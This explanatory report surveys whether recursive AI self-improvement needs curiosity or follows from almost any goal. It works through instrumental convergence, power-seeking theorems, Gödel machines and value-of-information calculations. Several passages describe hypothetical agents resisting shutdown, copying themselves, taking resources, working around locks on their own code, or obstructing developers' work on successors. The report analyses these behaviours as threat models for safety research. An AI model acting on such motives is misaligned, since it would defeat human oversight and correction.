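# Does recursive self-improvement need curiosity, or does any goal lead to it?

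## The question and what would answer it

Suppose a researcher asks an AI system to prove a difficult theorem. The system finds that its methods are too weak, so it spends a week writing a better theorem prover before trying the theorem. Suppose another system also writes better and better theorem provers, not because anyone has asked it to prove something but because it values learning how proofs work. An observer might not be able to tell the two systems apart from the code alone. But once the first system had proved its theorem, it would have no more reason to build provers, while the second would continue.

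Researchers disagree about what might lead an AI system to improve itself repeatedly. If almost any goal would, then giving a system a narrow task offers little protection against unwanted self-improvement. If curiosity is necessary, developers might prevent self-improvement by leaving curiosity out. If it happens because people assign the work, then those people largely control whether it happens.

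### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which improvements to a system raise its ability to make further improvements. A chess program that gets better at chess is not improving recursively, because playing better chess does not help it write chess programs. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with distinguishing, in the 2000s, between improving a system's capacity to improve and improving its performance at a task. I. J. Good had already argued in the 1960s that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) dates the first concrete algorithms to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1987.

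Much of what people call self-improvement is not recursive. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes three grades, which the theorem prover can illustrate. If the prover repairs a failed proof and then forgets the repair, the improvement is local. If it keeps a library of useful lemmas for later problems, the improvement persists. The improvement is recursive only if the prover changes the procedure it uses to generate and test new versions of itself.

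The "self" need not be a single program. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues define recursive self-improvement as AI assisting its own research and development, and use "self" in a purely structural sense. They say the improvement can come from better code, from data that one generation of models produces and the next learns from, or from a division of labour among many agents. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a whole research system that includes human researchers. Eric Drexler had gone further in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, arguing that agents which transform themselves have no natural role in recursive improvement, because automated research achieves it more directly.

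Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses the term more strictly, for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The company wrote that nobody had achieved this. Genewein and colleagues' definition is broader, and by it weak forms of the loop are arguably already running. The broader definition suits a question about motives better because it leaves open which part of the loop drives the improvement.

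### Goals, rewards and curiosity

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it serves a final goal, as when an agent that wants to prove a theorem tries to build a better prover. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would share many instrumental ones, including self-improvement. This thesis is called instrumental convergence. But Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that whether resources or continued operation become instrumentally valuable depends on the system and the constraints on it.

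In training, a reward is a number that a learning algorithm uses to strengthen some behaviours and weaken others. An extrinsic reward is given for success at a task that someone set from outside. Developers use extrinsic rewards when they train a language model on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own learning or experience. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) recounts that early versions rewarded the agent for surprise. This has a known flaw, because a television showing random static will surprise an agent forever without teaching it anything. Later versions reward learning progress, the rate at which the agent's prediction errors shrink.

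A training signal and a final goal are different things, so an agent trained with intrinsic reward is not necessarily curious, and one trained with extrinsic reward may be. An agent rewarded only for finishing tasks might come to value exploration itself, because exploring so often preceded success. Intrinsic reward, meanwhile, may not produce anything like interest. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) calls the usual methods a synthetic approximation, in which the agent has an incentive to find solutions with certain properties but no particular interest in the task.

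The word "curiosity" is also ambiguous. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) notes that scientists have used it as an umbrella term for all kinds of information-seeking in people and animals and, more narrowly, for the desire for one particular piece of information. *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes the pleasure people take in discovery, the drive that evolution used to produce exploration, and exploration itself. In this report, "curiosity" means the motive of seeking information or novelty as a final goal, and "information-seeking" means gathering information as a means to something else.

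An agent without curiosity can still have good reason to investigate, because learning something before acting can help it reach its goal. The expected gain is called the value of information. Suppose the theorem prover could run a one-hour test with a 20 per cent chance of exposing a flaw, and catching the flaw now would save ten hours later. The test saves two hours on average and takes one, so an agent whose only goal is to prove the theorem should run it. Much of the dispute is about whether such calculations can replace curiosity everywhere, including where nobody can estimate the odds.

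Open-endedness, by contrast, is a property of a process, regardless of what any agent in it wants. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended, relative to an observer, if the items it produces are both novel and learnable. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after studying the first t items. Novelty requires that for any t and any later item T there is a still later item T′ that is harder to predict, so that L(t, T′) > L(t, T). Learnability requires that studying more items always reduces this error, so that L(t′, T) < L(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T. Random static isn't novel in this sense, because an observer soon learns its statistics and later items are no harder to predict. A television that keeps jumping between unrelated channels fails the learnability condition, since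 past channels don't help the observer predict the next.

Their first example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. It kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that they could then learn from, though its only goal was to win at Go. So a process can be open-ended even if the agent inside it has a fixed, narrow goal.

### Three answers

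The first answer is that any goal, or nearly any, leads to recursive self-improvement. A more capable agent achieves its goal better, so an agent that understands this has a reason to become more capable, whatever its goal. Defenders of this answer apply it only to agents that can improve themselves, recognise the option, and expect to gain more than they lose by it. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the companion argument that a mind can get the benefits of curiosity by calculating the value of information, without any taste for discovery. They allow that language models may be exceptions, with some instrumental strategies mixed into their final goals, as happened in humans.

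If the curiosity answer is right, a goal of this kind is not enough. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) makes the case in terms of motive. An agent that values learning progress will sooner or later reach the limits of its senses, memory or computing power, and will then prefer whatever relaxes the tightest limit. Curiosity thus creates pressure to expand capability even without a task. Hughes and colleagues make the case in terms of search. They argue that a superhuman system must keep producing discoveries, and that training on ever larger fixed datasets is unlikely to make it do so. Their argument reflects an older worry that pursuit of a fixed objective gets stuck, because the stepping stones to a good solution (intermediate results that later make a better one reachable) may score poorly themselves. Novelty search, which rewards difference instead of progress, grew out of that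 worry.

The remaining answer is that systems improve themselves because designers build them to and tell them to. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes self-improvement as the task of the coding agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code, so the agent doesn't have to come up with that goal itself. Anthropic likewise describes its own engineering as humans supplying the goal and the AI increasingly supplying the method. In *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) agree that existing self-improving agents mostly run on fixed loops designed by humans. They consider this a defect and argue that sustained improvement will require agents to evaluate and adapt their own learning.

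The answers can overlap. Csaky himself conjectures that an agent with realistic limits on energy and memory might be driven towards better prediction even without an intrinsic reward, because learning to predict saves effort. If so, ordinary goals would produce something close to curiosity.

### Three questions inside the dispute

Much of the argument goes wrong because participants are answering different questions. One question is what motive an agent would have to improve itself. Instrumental convergence is a claim only about motive. It does not imply that the agent's attempts will succeed, or that they will keep succeeding after the first round.

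Another question, about search, is what makes improvement continue. The answer may lie in how a system stores and selects its versions. A program can keep an archive of earlier variants, including ones that scored badly, so that the search can branch from them again. This preserves variants that could lead to better ones, without requiring any agent in the system to be curious. An agent might also be curious in every sense and still stagnate because it retains nothing it learns. So if a search that rewards novelty outperforms one that rewards score, this is good evidence about search but rather weak evidence about what agents want.

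It also matters who starts and maintains the loop. Most self-improving systems have an outer loop, a fixed program or human arrangement that tells the system to modify itself and decides which versions survive. Researchers measure a system's independence from this outer loop as "loop closure", though they do not all measure the same thing. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* measures how far the system itself sets tasks, obtains feedback, selects updates and commits them. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, focus on who validates each change: a person who reviews it, a person who audits the results of an automatic check, or nobody. They acknowledge that their scheme takes the objective as given, so a loop could count as fully closed even if a human chose its objective.

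Outside help can also be easy to miss in a program that seems to improve itself. EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program of the early 1980s, rewrote its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues explain that its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules.

### What each answer predicts

The three answers can agree about a system that is improving itself successfully. They come apart when someone changes the circumstances.

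| Circumstance | If any goal suffices | If curiosity is required | If the push comes from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement becomes more useful to the task | The agent does more of it | Little changes unless there is also more to learn | Little changes unless the instructions do |
| The agent has a task, and nobody mentions self-improvement | It appears whenever the expected benefit exceeds the cost | It appears where there is something to learn, even at the task's expense | It does not appear |
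| The agent has no task | It does not appear, unless training left a standing goal | It appears anyway | It does not appear |
| Two actions serve the task equally well, and one teaches more | The agent has no preference, unless the knowledge may help later | The agent takes the more informative action | The agent has no systematic preference |
| Developers remove the intrinsic reward or the search for novelty | Improvement continues while it still pays | Improvement fades or stalls | Improvement continues if the outer loop still demands it |
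| Developers remove the outer loop | The agent looks for another way to improve | The agent keeps exploring | Improvement stops |

The row about equally useful actions follows a behavioural test that Amayuelas and colleagues propose for distinguishing an agent that acts in order to learn from one that merely learns while acting. Their version also includes an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributed. When the experimenter switches off the intrinsic signal, the agent's preference for the informative action should disappear. Without this check, the agent could prefer information simply because it might help with future tasks.

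Finding that an agent improves itself less when doing so takes more resources would not show that any goal suffices, because Csaky's curious agent also takes its use of computing and memory into account. He would count it against his hypothesis if the agent kept acquiring better senses or tools regardless of the resources required. To separate the answers, we need to know whether the agent weighs those resources against progress on its task or progress in learning.

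An agent that never tries to improve itself may lack the ability, or its task may be too short for self-improvement to be worth the effort. The instrumental argument predicts no attempt in the second case. Evaluators therefore distinguish capability, what a model can do, from propensity, what it tends to do when it has a choice. Only propensity is evidence about motive, and an experiment can measure it only if the agent is able to improve itself, would benefit from doing so, and is free not to. If the agent is told to improve itself, success shows that it can, but leaves open whether it would have done so in pursuit of some other goal.

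The condition with no task is the hardest to arrange. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) asks what an already capable agent does when no reward, checker or curriculum specifies which activities are worth pursuing. Even then, the agent has habits from training, and a model rewarded for months for solving problems may look for more problems to solve. If it starts building tools in an empty workspace, the cause could be curiosity or a goal its developers instilled before the experiment.

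## The argument that almost any goal favours self-improvement

### Omohundro's argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the best-known case for the any-goal answer at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, and he published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). His example was a chess-playing robot. Unless its designers were very careful, he argued, it would resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, all in order to play chess. The part of his argument that concerns self-improvement has four premises:

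1. An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and whatever kind of program the system is.
2. Once the system is powerful enough, those actions include changing its own software or hardware.
3. A change that makes its algorithms more efficient, or speeds up its learning, improves everything it does afterwards.
4. The system can predict this well enough to act on it.

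Omohundro concludes that almost every sufficiently powerful system will have a strong motive to improve itself.

The third premise, however, depends on what the goal is. Omohundro says that an improved system performs better "forever", and a robot that aims to win as many games as possible over an indefinite career would benefit for as long as it runs. But a robot that aims to win one game tonight has only a few hours to make up the time it spends on the upgrade. So the argument is strongest for goals with no end date, and Omohundro's robot seems to have such a goal.

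Designers might try to make the second premise false by locking the system out of its own code. Omohundro expects this to fail, because a capable system would treat the lock as another problem to solve. Even a system averse to editing itself could build another agent to do the work, or write an interpreter on top of its code and improve that. But this argument assumes that the system is already very capable and has a lot to gain, so it gives little reason to expect such behaviour from a program that can only choose chess moves.

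Omohundro also argues that a system has reason to be careful about modifying itself. If a change accidentally altered its goal, it would spend its whole future working towards something it does not now want. He therefore expects it to study itself closely and write down its goal explicitly before it modifies anything. He also expects it to remove inconsistencies where the repair doesn't take too many resources. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles until it ran out of money.

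His earlier paper *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) lists efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity among the drives that self-improving systems would develop. He uses "creativity" to mean developing new concepts, algorithms and devices. If he is right, an agent could become inventive without valuing novelty for its own sake.

### Bostrom's qualifications

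The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more guarded version of the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that "cognitive enhancement", or better reasoning and intelligence, is an instrumental goal for many types of agent. He avoided Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

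His rule has important exceptions, because an enhancement has to be useful for the agent's particular goal and situation. An agent whose probability estimates contradict one another will lose money to a bookmaker who can exploit them, but if it never meets such a bookmaker, correcting the estimates may be wasted effort. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. Knowledge and intelligence also take time, storage and processing power, so sometimes an agent does better with less of them. For example, the sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

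Bostrom confidently assigns a very high value to cognitive enhancement only when an agent has fairly unbounded goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence. That agent could use its lead to shape the whole future. This gives little support to the claim that an agent with a modest task will want to be smarter.

Bostrom argues that a modest goal is less safe than it looks. Suppose an agent wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them again, since it can never be quite certain that it counted correctly, and it could keep acquiring resources to count more carefully. Bostrom adds the condition that the agent must have no relevant reason to avoid the extra checking. If it has even a slight preference for using less computing time, the benefit of another count soon becomes too small to justify the time.

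An agent also won't necessarily do everything that would help it achieve its goals. In defining instrumental convergence, Bostrom moves from what would help an agent to what it will do in a single sentence. Thorstad (2026) separates the two in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Likewise, a coding agent might work faster after retraining itself but still leave its weights alone because it also values staying within its permissions. Thorstad is arguing against the much stronger claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Many forms of self-improvement require no comparable sacrifice of the agent's other goals, so usefulness is a better reason to expect them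 than to expect power-seeking on that scale.

### When an upgrade is worth making

A small calculation shows how much depends on the task. Suppose an agent has T hours before a deadline and wants to get as much work done as possible. An upgrade would take r hours and multiply its speed by m, but with probability p it would ruin the work and leave nothing. Without the upgrade, the agent does T hours' worth of work. With it, the agent can expect (1 − p)(T − r)m hours' worth, measured at its old speed. Upgrading therefore pays if

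(1 − p)(T − r)m > T.

Suppose the upgrade takes 20 hours (r = 20) and makes the agent 1.5 times as fast (m = 1.5). With no risk, the break-even point is T = 60, because the agent gives up 20 hours and does 60 hours' worth of work in the remaining 40. With a 20 per cent chance of ruin, the break-even point doubles to T = 120. If the chance of ruin is one in three or more, the upgrade is never worthwhile, however long the task, because the risk cancels the whole gain in speed. In general, the chance of ruin, p, has to be below 1 − 1/m. A tenfold speed-up could therefore justify a risk of almost 90 per cent, given enough time, so long as the agent cares only about its average output.

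If an agent's goal has a cap that it can already reach, it has no reason to upgrade itself. An agent that needs only 50 hours' worth of work and has 100 hours will finish anyway, and the upgrade can only add risk. But if the job needs 110 hours' worth of work, the agent is certain to fail at its present speed, while a successful upgrade would let it do 120 hours' worth in the same time, so even a strictly limited goal favours the upgrade.

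So far this is a single improvement, so it isn't recursive. Suppose first that the upgrade speeds up work on the task but doesn't help with further upgrades, so each new one takes another 20 hours. A risk-free agent that starts with 70 hours should upgrade once. It then has 50 hours left, which is below the break-even point of 60, so it should stop upgrading and do the task.

Now suppose the upgrade also speeds up the work of upgrading. The remaining 50 hours are then worth 75 hours at the old speed for every purpose. The agent has more effective time than it started with, so it has a stronger reason to upgrade again. A second upgrade raises the total to 82.5 hours and a third to 93.75. An agent that starts with only 50 hours loses effective time with each upgrade, falling to 45 hours and then 37.5. Without risk, recursion doesn't change the break-even point, but an agent above that point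 no longer has a reason to stop.

Recursion can also justify a risky first upgrade. If each upgrade again carries a 20 per cent chance of ruin and the agent has 100 hours, a single upgrade would reduce its expected output from 100 to 96. Four recursive upgrades would raise it to about 107, even though the agent would have a 59 per cent chance of ending up with nothing. An agent that maximises expected output would take that gamble, but its owner might well prefer the 100 hours of work.

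All this assumes that each upgrade is as good as the last. If the second one improved speed by only 25 per cent, it would need 100 hours to break even, and the agent with 75 hours would stop after one. The agent also has to estimate m and p before it starts, and the value of information determines how much effort it should put into estimating them.

### A machine that must prove its rewrites useful

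Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program that makes a comparison of this kind before every change to itself. The machine in his *Gödel Machines* (2003) starts with an ordinary problem solver that works on the user's task and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The searcher has axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code and the utility function, the formula that scores how well the machine is doing. It generates candidate proofs, looking for one that shows that switching to some new program now would bring more expected utility than continuing to search. As soon as it finds one, the machine runs the new program, which may rewrite any part of the code, including the searcher.

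The test is strict because it compares making a rewrite now with searching further. Suppose the searcher finds a rewrite that would double the machine's speed, but another hour of searching would probably turn up one that makes it ten times faster. If the machine has plenty of time left, the required theorem is false for the first rewrite, so the search continues. According to *The New AI*, another of Schmidhuber's papers, a rewrite passes only if no alternative is worth waiting for. Schmidhuber therefore calls the rewrites globally optimal, meaning optimal relative to the axioms and the utility function.

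*2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007) allows the user to define the machine's utility function arbitrarily, and the function needs no term for curiosity or self-improvement. But the machine won't rewrite itself for every goal. If it has ten minutes left to run, it may find no rewrite worth the time, in which case it will finish with its original code. It may even delete its proof searcher if it can prove that the searcher uses more resources than its discoveries are worth, and without a replacement it could not improve itself further.

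The Gödel machine thus shows that a system can improve itself in pursuit of any goal, provided it can prove that the improvement helps. It is weaker evidence that an agent would think of improving itself, because Schmidhuber built in the search for rewrites from the start. The machine also cannot adopt a change that would probably help unless it can prove the benefit from its axioms. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), Schmidhuber acknowledged that nobody had yet built a practical version.

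### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Bostrom's thesis is about "a wide range" of goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) try to make that phrase precise in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They hold the environment constant, vary the rewards, and ask which actions are best for most of those rewards.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork and cares only about where it ends up. Going left leads to outcome A, while going right lets it choose among B, C and D. We don't know what the agent values, so we treat the reward for each outcome as an independent random draw from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four outcomes is then equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them lie to the right, so going right is best with probability 3/4. The agent doesn't need to value having options for their own sake for this to hold.

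Turner and colleagues' main theorems don't need the random draws. Take any four different rewards and list the 24 ways of assigning them to the outcomes. The highest reward falls on A in 6 of these and on the right-hand side in 18. The general result is that if the possibilities one action opens up include a copy of those another opens up, once we relabel the states, then the action with more possibilities is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards. (The environment must also meet some conditions about which states the agent can reach by other routes.)

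They define the power of a state s as the average, over possible rewards, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. V* is the value of the best possible policy. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, outcome A has a power of 1/2 and the junction has a power of 3/4.

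The clearest application is to shutdown, which resembles outcome A because an agent that is off can't move to any other state. For an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, staying on is best under most reward functions. In Pac-Man, for instance, avoiding the ghosts is best under most reward functions, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's score. As with upgrades, the result depends on the horizon. With independent, identically distributed rewards and γ = 0, only the next state's reward counts, so left and right are equally likely to be best.

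Applying the theorems to self-improvement requires several more assumptions. The agents in them already follow the best possible policy, so they have no intelligence to gain. We therefore have to represent an upgrade as an action in the environment that leads to a state from which more outcomes can be reached. We also have to assume that upgrading makes more outcomes reachable than it rules out. An agent that needs an answer by tonight, for example, has to skip an upgrade that takes until tomorrow. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions, and they only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. This addresses the assumption of perfect planning but leaves open whether upgrades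 have the structure the theory requires.

The assumption that is easiest to dispute is that we can learn about real agents by counting rearrangements. Thorstad tests it by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Then either designers have an easy remedy for agents that avoid shutdown, or a sensible agent would see that these states are all much the same, and their number should never have mattered much. The small choice has the same weakness. If B, C and D are three names for one result and always have the same reward, going right is best with probability 1/2 instead of 3/4.

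An upgraded theorem prover could do thousands of things that the original could not, but an agent whose goal is to prove one theorem would be indifferent between most of them. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Turner and colleagues accept that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. But they argue that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. The counting argument is therefore most useful when designers have little control over what an agent ends up wanting, and least useful when we know the agent's goal.

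### Resources, and the trouble with modelling intelligence

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, count resources instead of outcomes. They divide the universe into regions. In each region, the agent takes actions that may consume or produce resources, which can include technology. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states.

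Suppose an agent is indifferent to what happens in one region of its world. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for that region that may need some resources at first but eventually replaces them, as solar panels can generate the energy used to build them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if a cheap lunch would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without resources from the region, every optimal strategy exploits the region. If the agent cares a little about the region, the result still holds as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most the agent could lose in the region.

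The toy example is a universe made of bits. The agent wants bits to be 1s, and values them more in some regions than in others. It can destroy a bit to gain a unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to flip a bit. If it is indifferent to a region and there are enough 0s elsewhere, it destroys every bit in that region or all but one.

By analogy, an agent that is indifferent to how its own code looks has no reason to leave the code alone if a rewrite would bring a net gain. But the analogy is loose, because the agent in this model values only the final state, so delay in itself doesn't matter to it, and an upgrade that might destroy its work isn't a "cheap lunch". Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that they can represent "intelligence enhancement" only crudely. They suggest one could model it by letting the agent act once every hundred turns until it acquires a certain resource, and more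 often after that. But their agent, like Turner's, already finds the best strategy. They expect that a model of agents with limited reasoning might reveal incentives to acquire computing power and become more rational, which Omohundro's argument needs. So these theorems support acquiring options and resources more directly than they support becoming smarter.

### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses ordinary decision theory and reaches a more mixed result. Gallow finds that rationality alone biases an agent with randomly selected desires towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving its desires, and towards keeping more choices open for later.

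None of these biases is specifically towards self-improvement, and they can favour different choices about an upgrade. A more capable agent could leave less to chance in future and would have more options. But the upgrade is itself a gamble and may change the agent's desires. When asked about such conflicts, Gallow replied that he had no idea which bias would outweigh the others in a particular decision.

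Part of the dispute is whether to compare plans in pairs or ask which plan is best overall. An agent with random desires might have twelve complete plans, ten of which begin with an upgrade. If each plan is equally likely to be the best, there is a ten in twelve chance that the best one begins with an upgrade, and instrumental convergence is a claim about this probability. In a direct comparison between two plans, each may still be equally likely to come out ahead, which looks like neutrality about upgrading. Whether real environments offer ten such plans or two is an empirical matter, and so is the distribution of desires. Gallow considers his probability distribution over desires the part of his argument most open to objection, and asks critics to say which distribution they would use instead.

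### Does an agent care about speed?

A more basic objection is that having a goal doesn't mean wanting to achieve it quickly or efficiently. An agent told to get to Africa, but not how, could sit still until continental drift carries it there. People find this absurd because evolution made them impatient. If nobody gave the agent a preference about time, it has no reason to hurry, and so no reason to become faster. On this view, self-improvement is like friendliness to humans, a complicated behaviour that an agent will show only if its designers build it in.

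The objection holds for an agent that can wait in perfect safety for a result that is sure to come, but few agents are that safe. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed each year has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. If its only goal is to be in Africa, it therefore has a reason to leave soon, even if it doesn't care about speed. Designers also tend to make time part of the goal, because people who want a problem solved usually want the answer within their lifetimes. And if an upgrade makes success more likely, a maximiser needs no separate preference for efficiency to favour it, because it already ranks plans by their chance of success.

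The rest of the objection concerns Omohundro's first premise. A program cannot use a goal without a procedure for comparing ways to reach it, and somebody has to supply the first version of that procedure. Having a goal does not by itself make a program consider changing itself as a way to reach that goal. A chess engine, for example, never considers faster hardware because it searches only over moves.

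### Can an agent trust its successor?

Omohundro and Bostrom both expect an agent to protect its goal while it improves itself. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that rationality does not require this. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has. They argue that giving up a goal does not in itself break this rule. The agent may have done everything its goal required before the change, and afterwards it no longer has that goal, so it never fails to pursue a goal it has at the time.

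One reply, suggested by Bostrom's reasoning, is that an agent will do more for its present goal in future if it still has that goal. An agent that chooses among futures by its present goal will therefore rank those in which it forgets the goal rather low. The disagreement is partly about whether rationality governs only the means to current goals or also the choice among whole futures. It matters less for self-improvement than for goal preservation, which is what Southan and colleagues dispute. If they are right, an agent has one less reason to be cautious about upgrades. But it might also drop the goal that made upgrading worthwhile, and the instrumental argument would then give it no reason to continue.

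If the agent does want to protect its goal, it has the same problem with a more capable successor that humans have with a more capable AI. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), by the economist Joshua Gans, models this problem in an economy where stronger agents can take everything from weaker ones. A paperclip-making AI starts with no strength, and Gans assumes that it can improve only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals. To become powerful, it would need an AI that specialises in accumulating power. But that AI would soon be stronger than the paperclip maker and would use all the resources for its own purposes. The paperclip maker foresees that it would end up with no paperclips, so it leaves the other AI off.

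Gans argues that even a specialist given the goal of serving paperclip production could never be sure that it had accumulated enough power, or that nobody would need it again. So it would go on using resources that the paperclip maker wanted, and it would be strong enough to keep them.

The result has limits that support the view that any goal leads to self-improvement. Gans's AI does switch on research AIs that find better ways to make paperclips, because they have no power of their own and it can withhold resources from them. In the model, a narrow goal still leads to better technology, but not to the accumulation of power. Gans also says his conclusion fails for an integrated AI, one that can improve itself while committing its later versions to its original goal.

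The same fear could stop ordinary self-improvement. Even if an agent copies its objective exactly, training may give the successor different goals, which the successor would protect. Recognising this danger probably takes less skill than doing advanced machine-learning research, which probably takes less skill than guaranteeing a successor's goals. So an agent may well understand the risk before it can prevent it, and choose not to improve itself.

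How far this holds depends on the upgrade. Faster processors, more memory or a better search tool need not change an agent's goals, and the agent could try small changes on temporary copies before adopting them. It could also keep backups, though a successor with different goals might refuse to restore them. In the break-even formula, fear of a successor raises p. That is enough to rule out a modest upgrade with a serious risk, but not necessarily a very large upgrade, and an agent that expects rivals or its own developers to replace it soon has less to lose by trying. The fear may restrain agents with complicated, humanlike values more than agents with simple goals, because a simple goal might make it easier to check that a successor shares it, although it is not obvious that simplicity helps much with this. Where human developers build the successor, an agent's reluctance makes no difference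 unless it can refuse or obstruct the work.

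## Whether a goal can do the work of curiosity

An agent deciding whether to upgrade itself has to find out what the upgrade would do, and it can choose only among upgrades it has thought of. A curious agent would look into possible upgrades and their effects anyway. For almost any goal to lead to self-improvement, an agent with some other goal must investigate them too, even when it can't yet tell what it will find or how the answer would help.

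### Investigating without a taste for it

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that calculating the value of information can replace curiosity. They write that people who expect every intelligent mind to be curious assume that a mind either delights in discovery or never investigates anything. But a chess player can protect pawns without being fond of them, and will probably play better that way, because a player who loves pawns may keep one it should sacrifice. Similarly, an agent that doesn't enjoy discovery wouldn't waste time on useless puzzle games.

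They also think human curiosity is a poor guide to what is worth knowing. For a long time people were satisfied with the explanation that an angry Thor caused lightning, while students who learn how it really works often find the mathematics dull, even though it is far more useful. Evolution shaped our curiosity long before anyone did physics and hasn't had time to adjust it. An agent that estimated the value of information directly could adjust much faster.

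Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that even an AI with a basic curiosity drive might replace it with a calculation, because the calculation would get it more of whatever else it wants. But an agent that values discovery for its own sake has the usual reason to protect a final goal, and would accept the change only if its other goals mattered more to it. Yudkowsky and Soares partly allow for this, since they expect the replacement in agents that don't otherwise prefer their present way of investigating. Their case that an agent wouldn't add curiosity to itself is therefore stronger than their case that it would remove curiosity it already had.

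What a trained AI starts with therefore matters a good deal. Yudkowsky and Soares think calculation is the most likely method for a superintelligence, but not a guaranteed one. Besides making an exception for language models, they suggest that an AI rewarded early in training for random exploration might develop its own instincts and desires about information, which they expect would differ from human curiosity.

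### Two levers

Suppose an agent has a fixed number of pulls to divide between two levers and wants the highest total payout. The left lever always pays 0.5. The right lever pays either 0.9 every time or 0.1 every time, and the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that it pays 0.9.

The agent expects its first pull of the right lever to pay 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, so trying it costs 0.16 compared with pulling the left lever. If the right lever pays 0.9, the agent can stay with it and gain 0.4 on every later pull. If it pays 0.1, the agent goes back to the left lever and loses nothing more. The trial is therefore worth 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for each later pull, and with n pulls in total its net value is

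0.12(n − 1) − 0.16.

This comes to −0.16 for one pull, −0.04 for two and +0.08 for three, so the agent should try the right lever only if it has at least three pulls. Its goal and beliefs are the same in every case, so the longer horizon alone makes it explore.

A curious agent would behave differently near the end. If it valued finding out at 0.2, it would try the right lever even with one pull left, when it could no longer use what it learned.

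The calculation is only as good as the agent's initial estimate. If the agent thinks 0.9 has a probability of only 0.05, trying the other lever lowers its expected reward by 0.36 on that pull and raises it by 0.02 on each later pull, so the trial is worthwhile only with at least 20 pulls in total. With ten pulls, the agent's beliefs justify staying with the left lever, so it would never discover that its estimate was too low. Even an ideal agent can have this problem. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its world and takes the actions with the highest expected reward, but Orseau notes in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* that it can settle into suboptimal behaviour.

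### Questions nobody has thought of

In the lever example, the agent already knows both possibilities. If it had never conceived of a lever that pays 0.9, it would in effect give that outcome a probability of zero, and trying the lever would not be worthwhile however many pulls the agent had.

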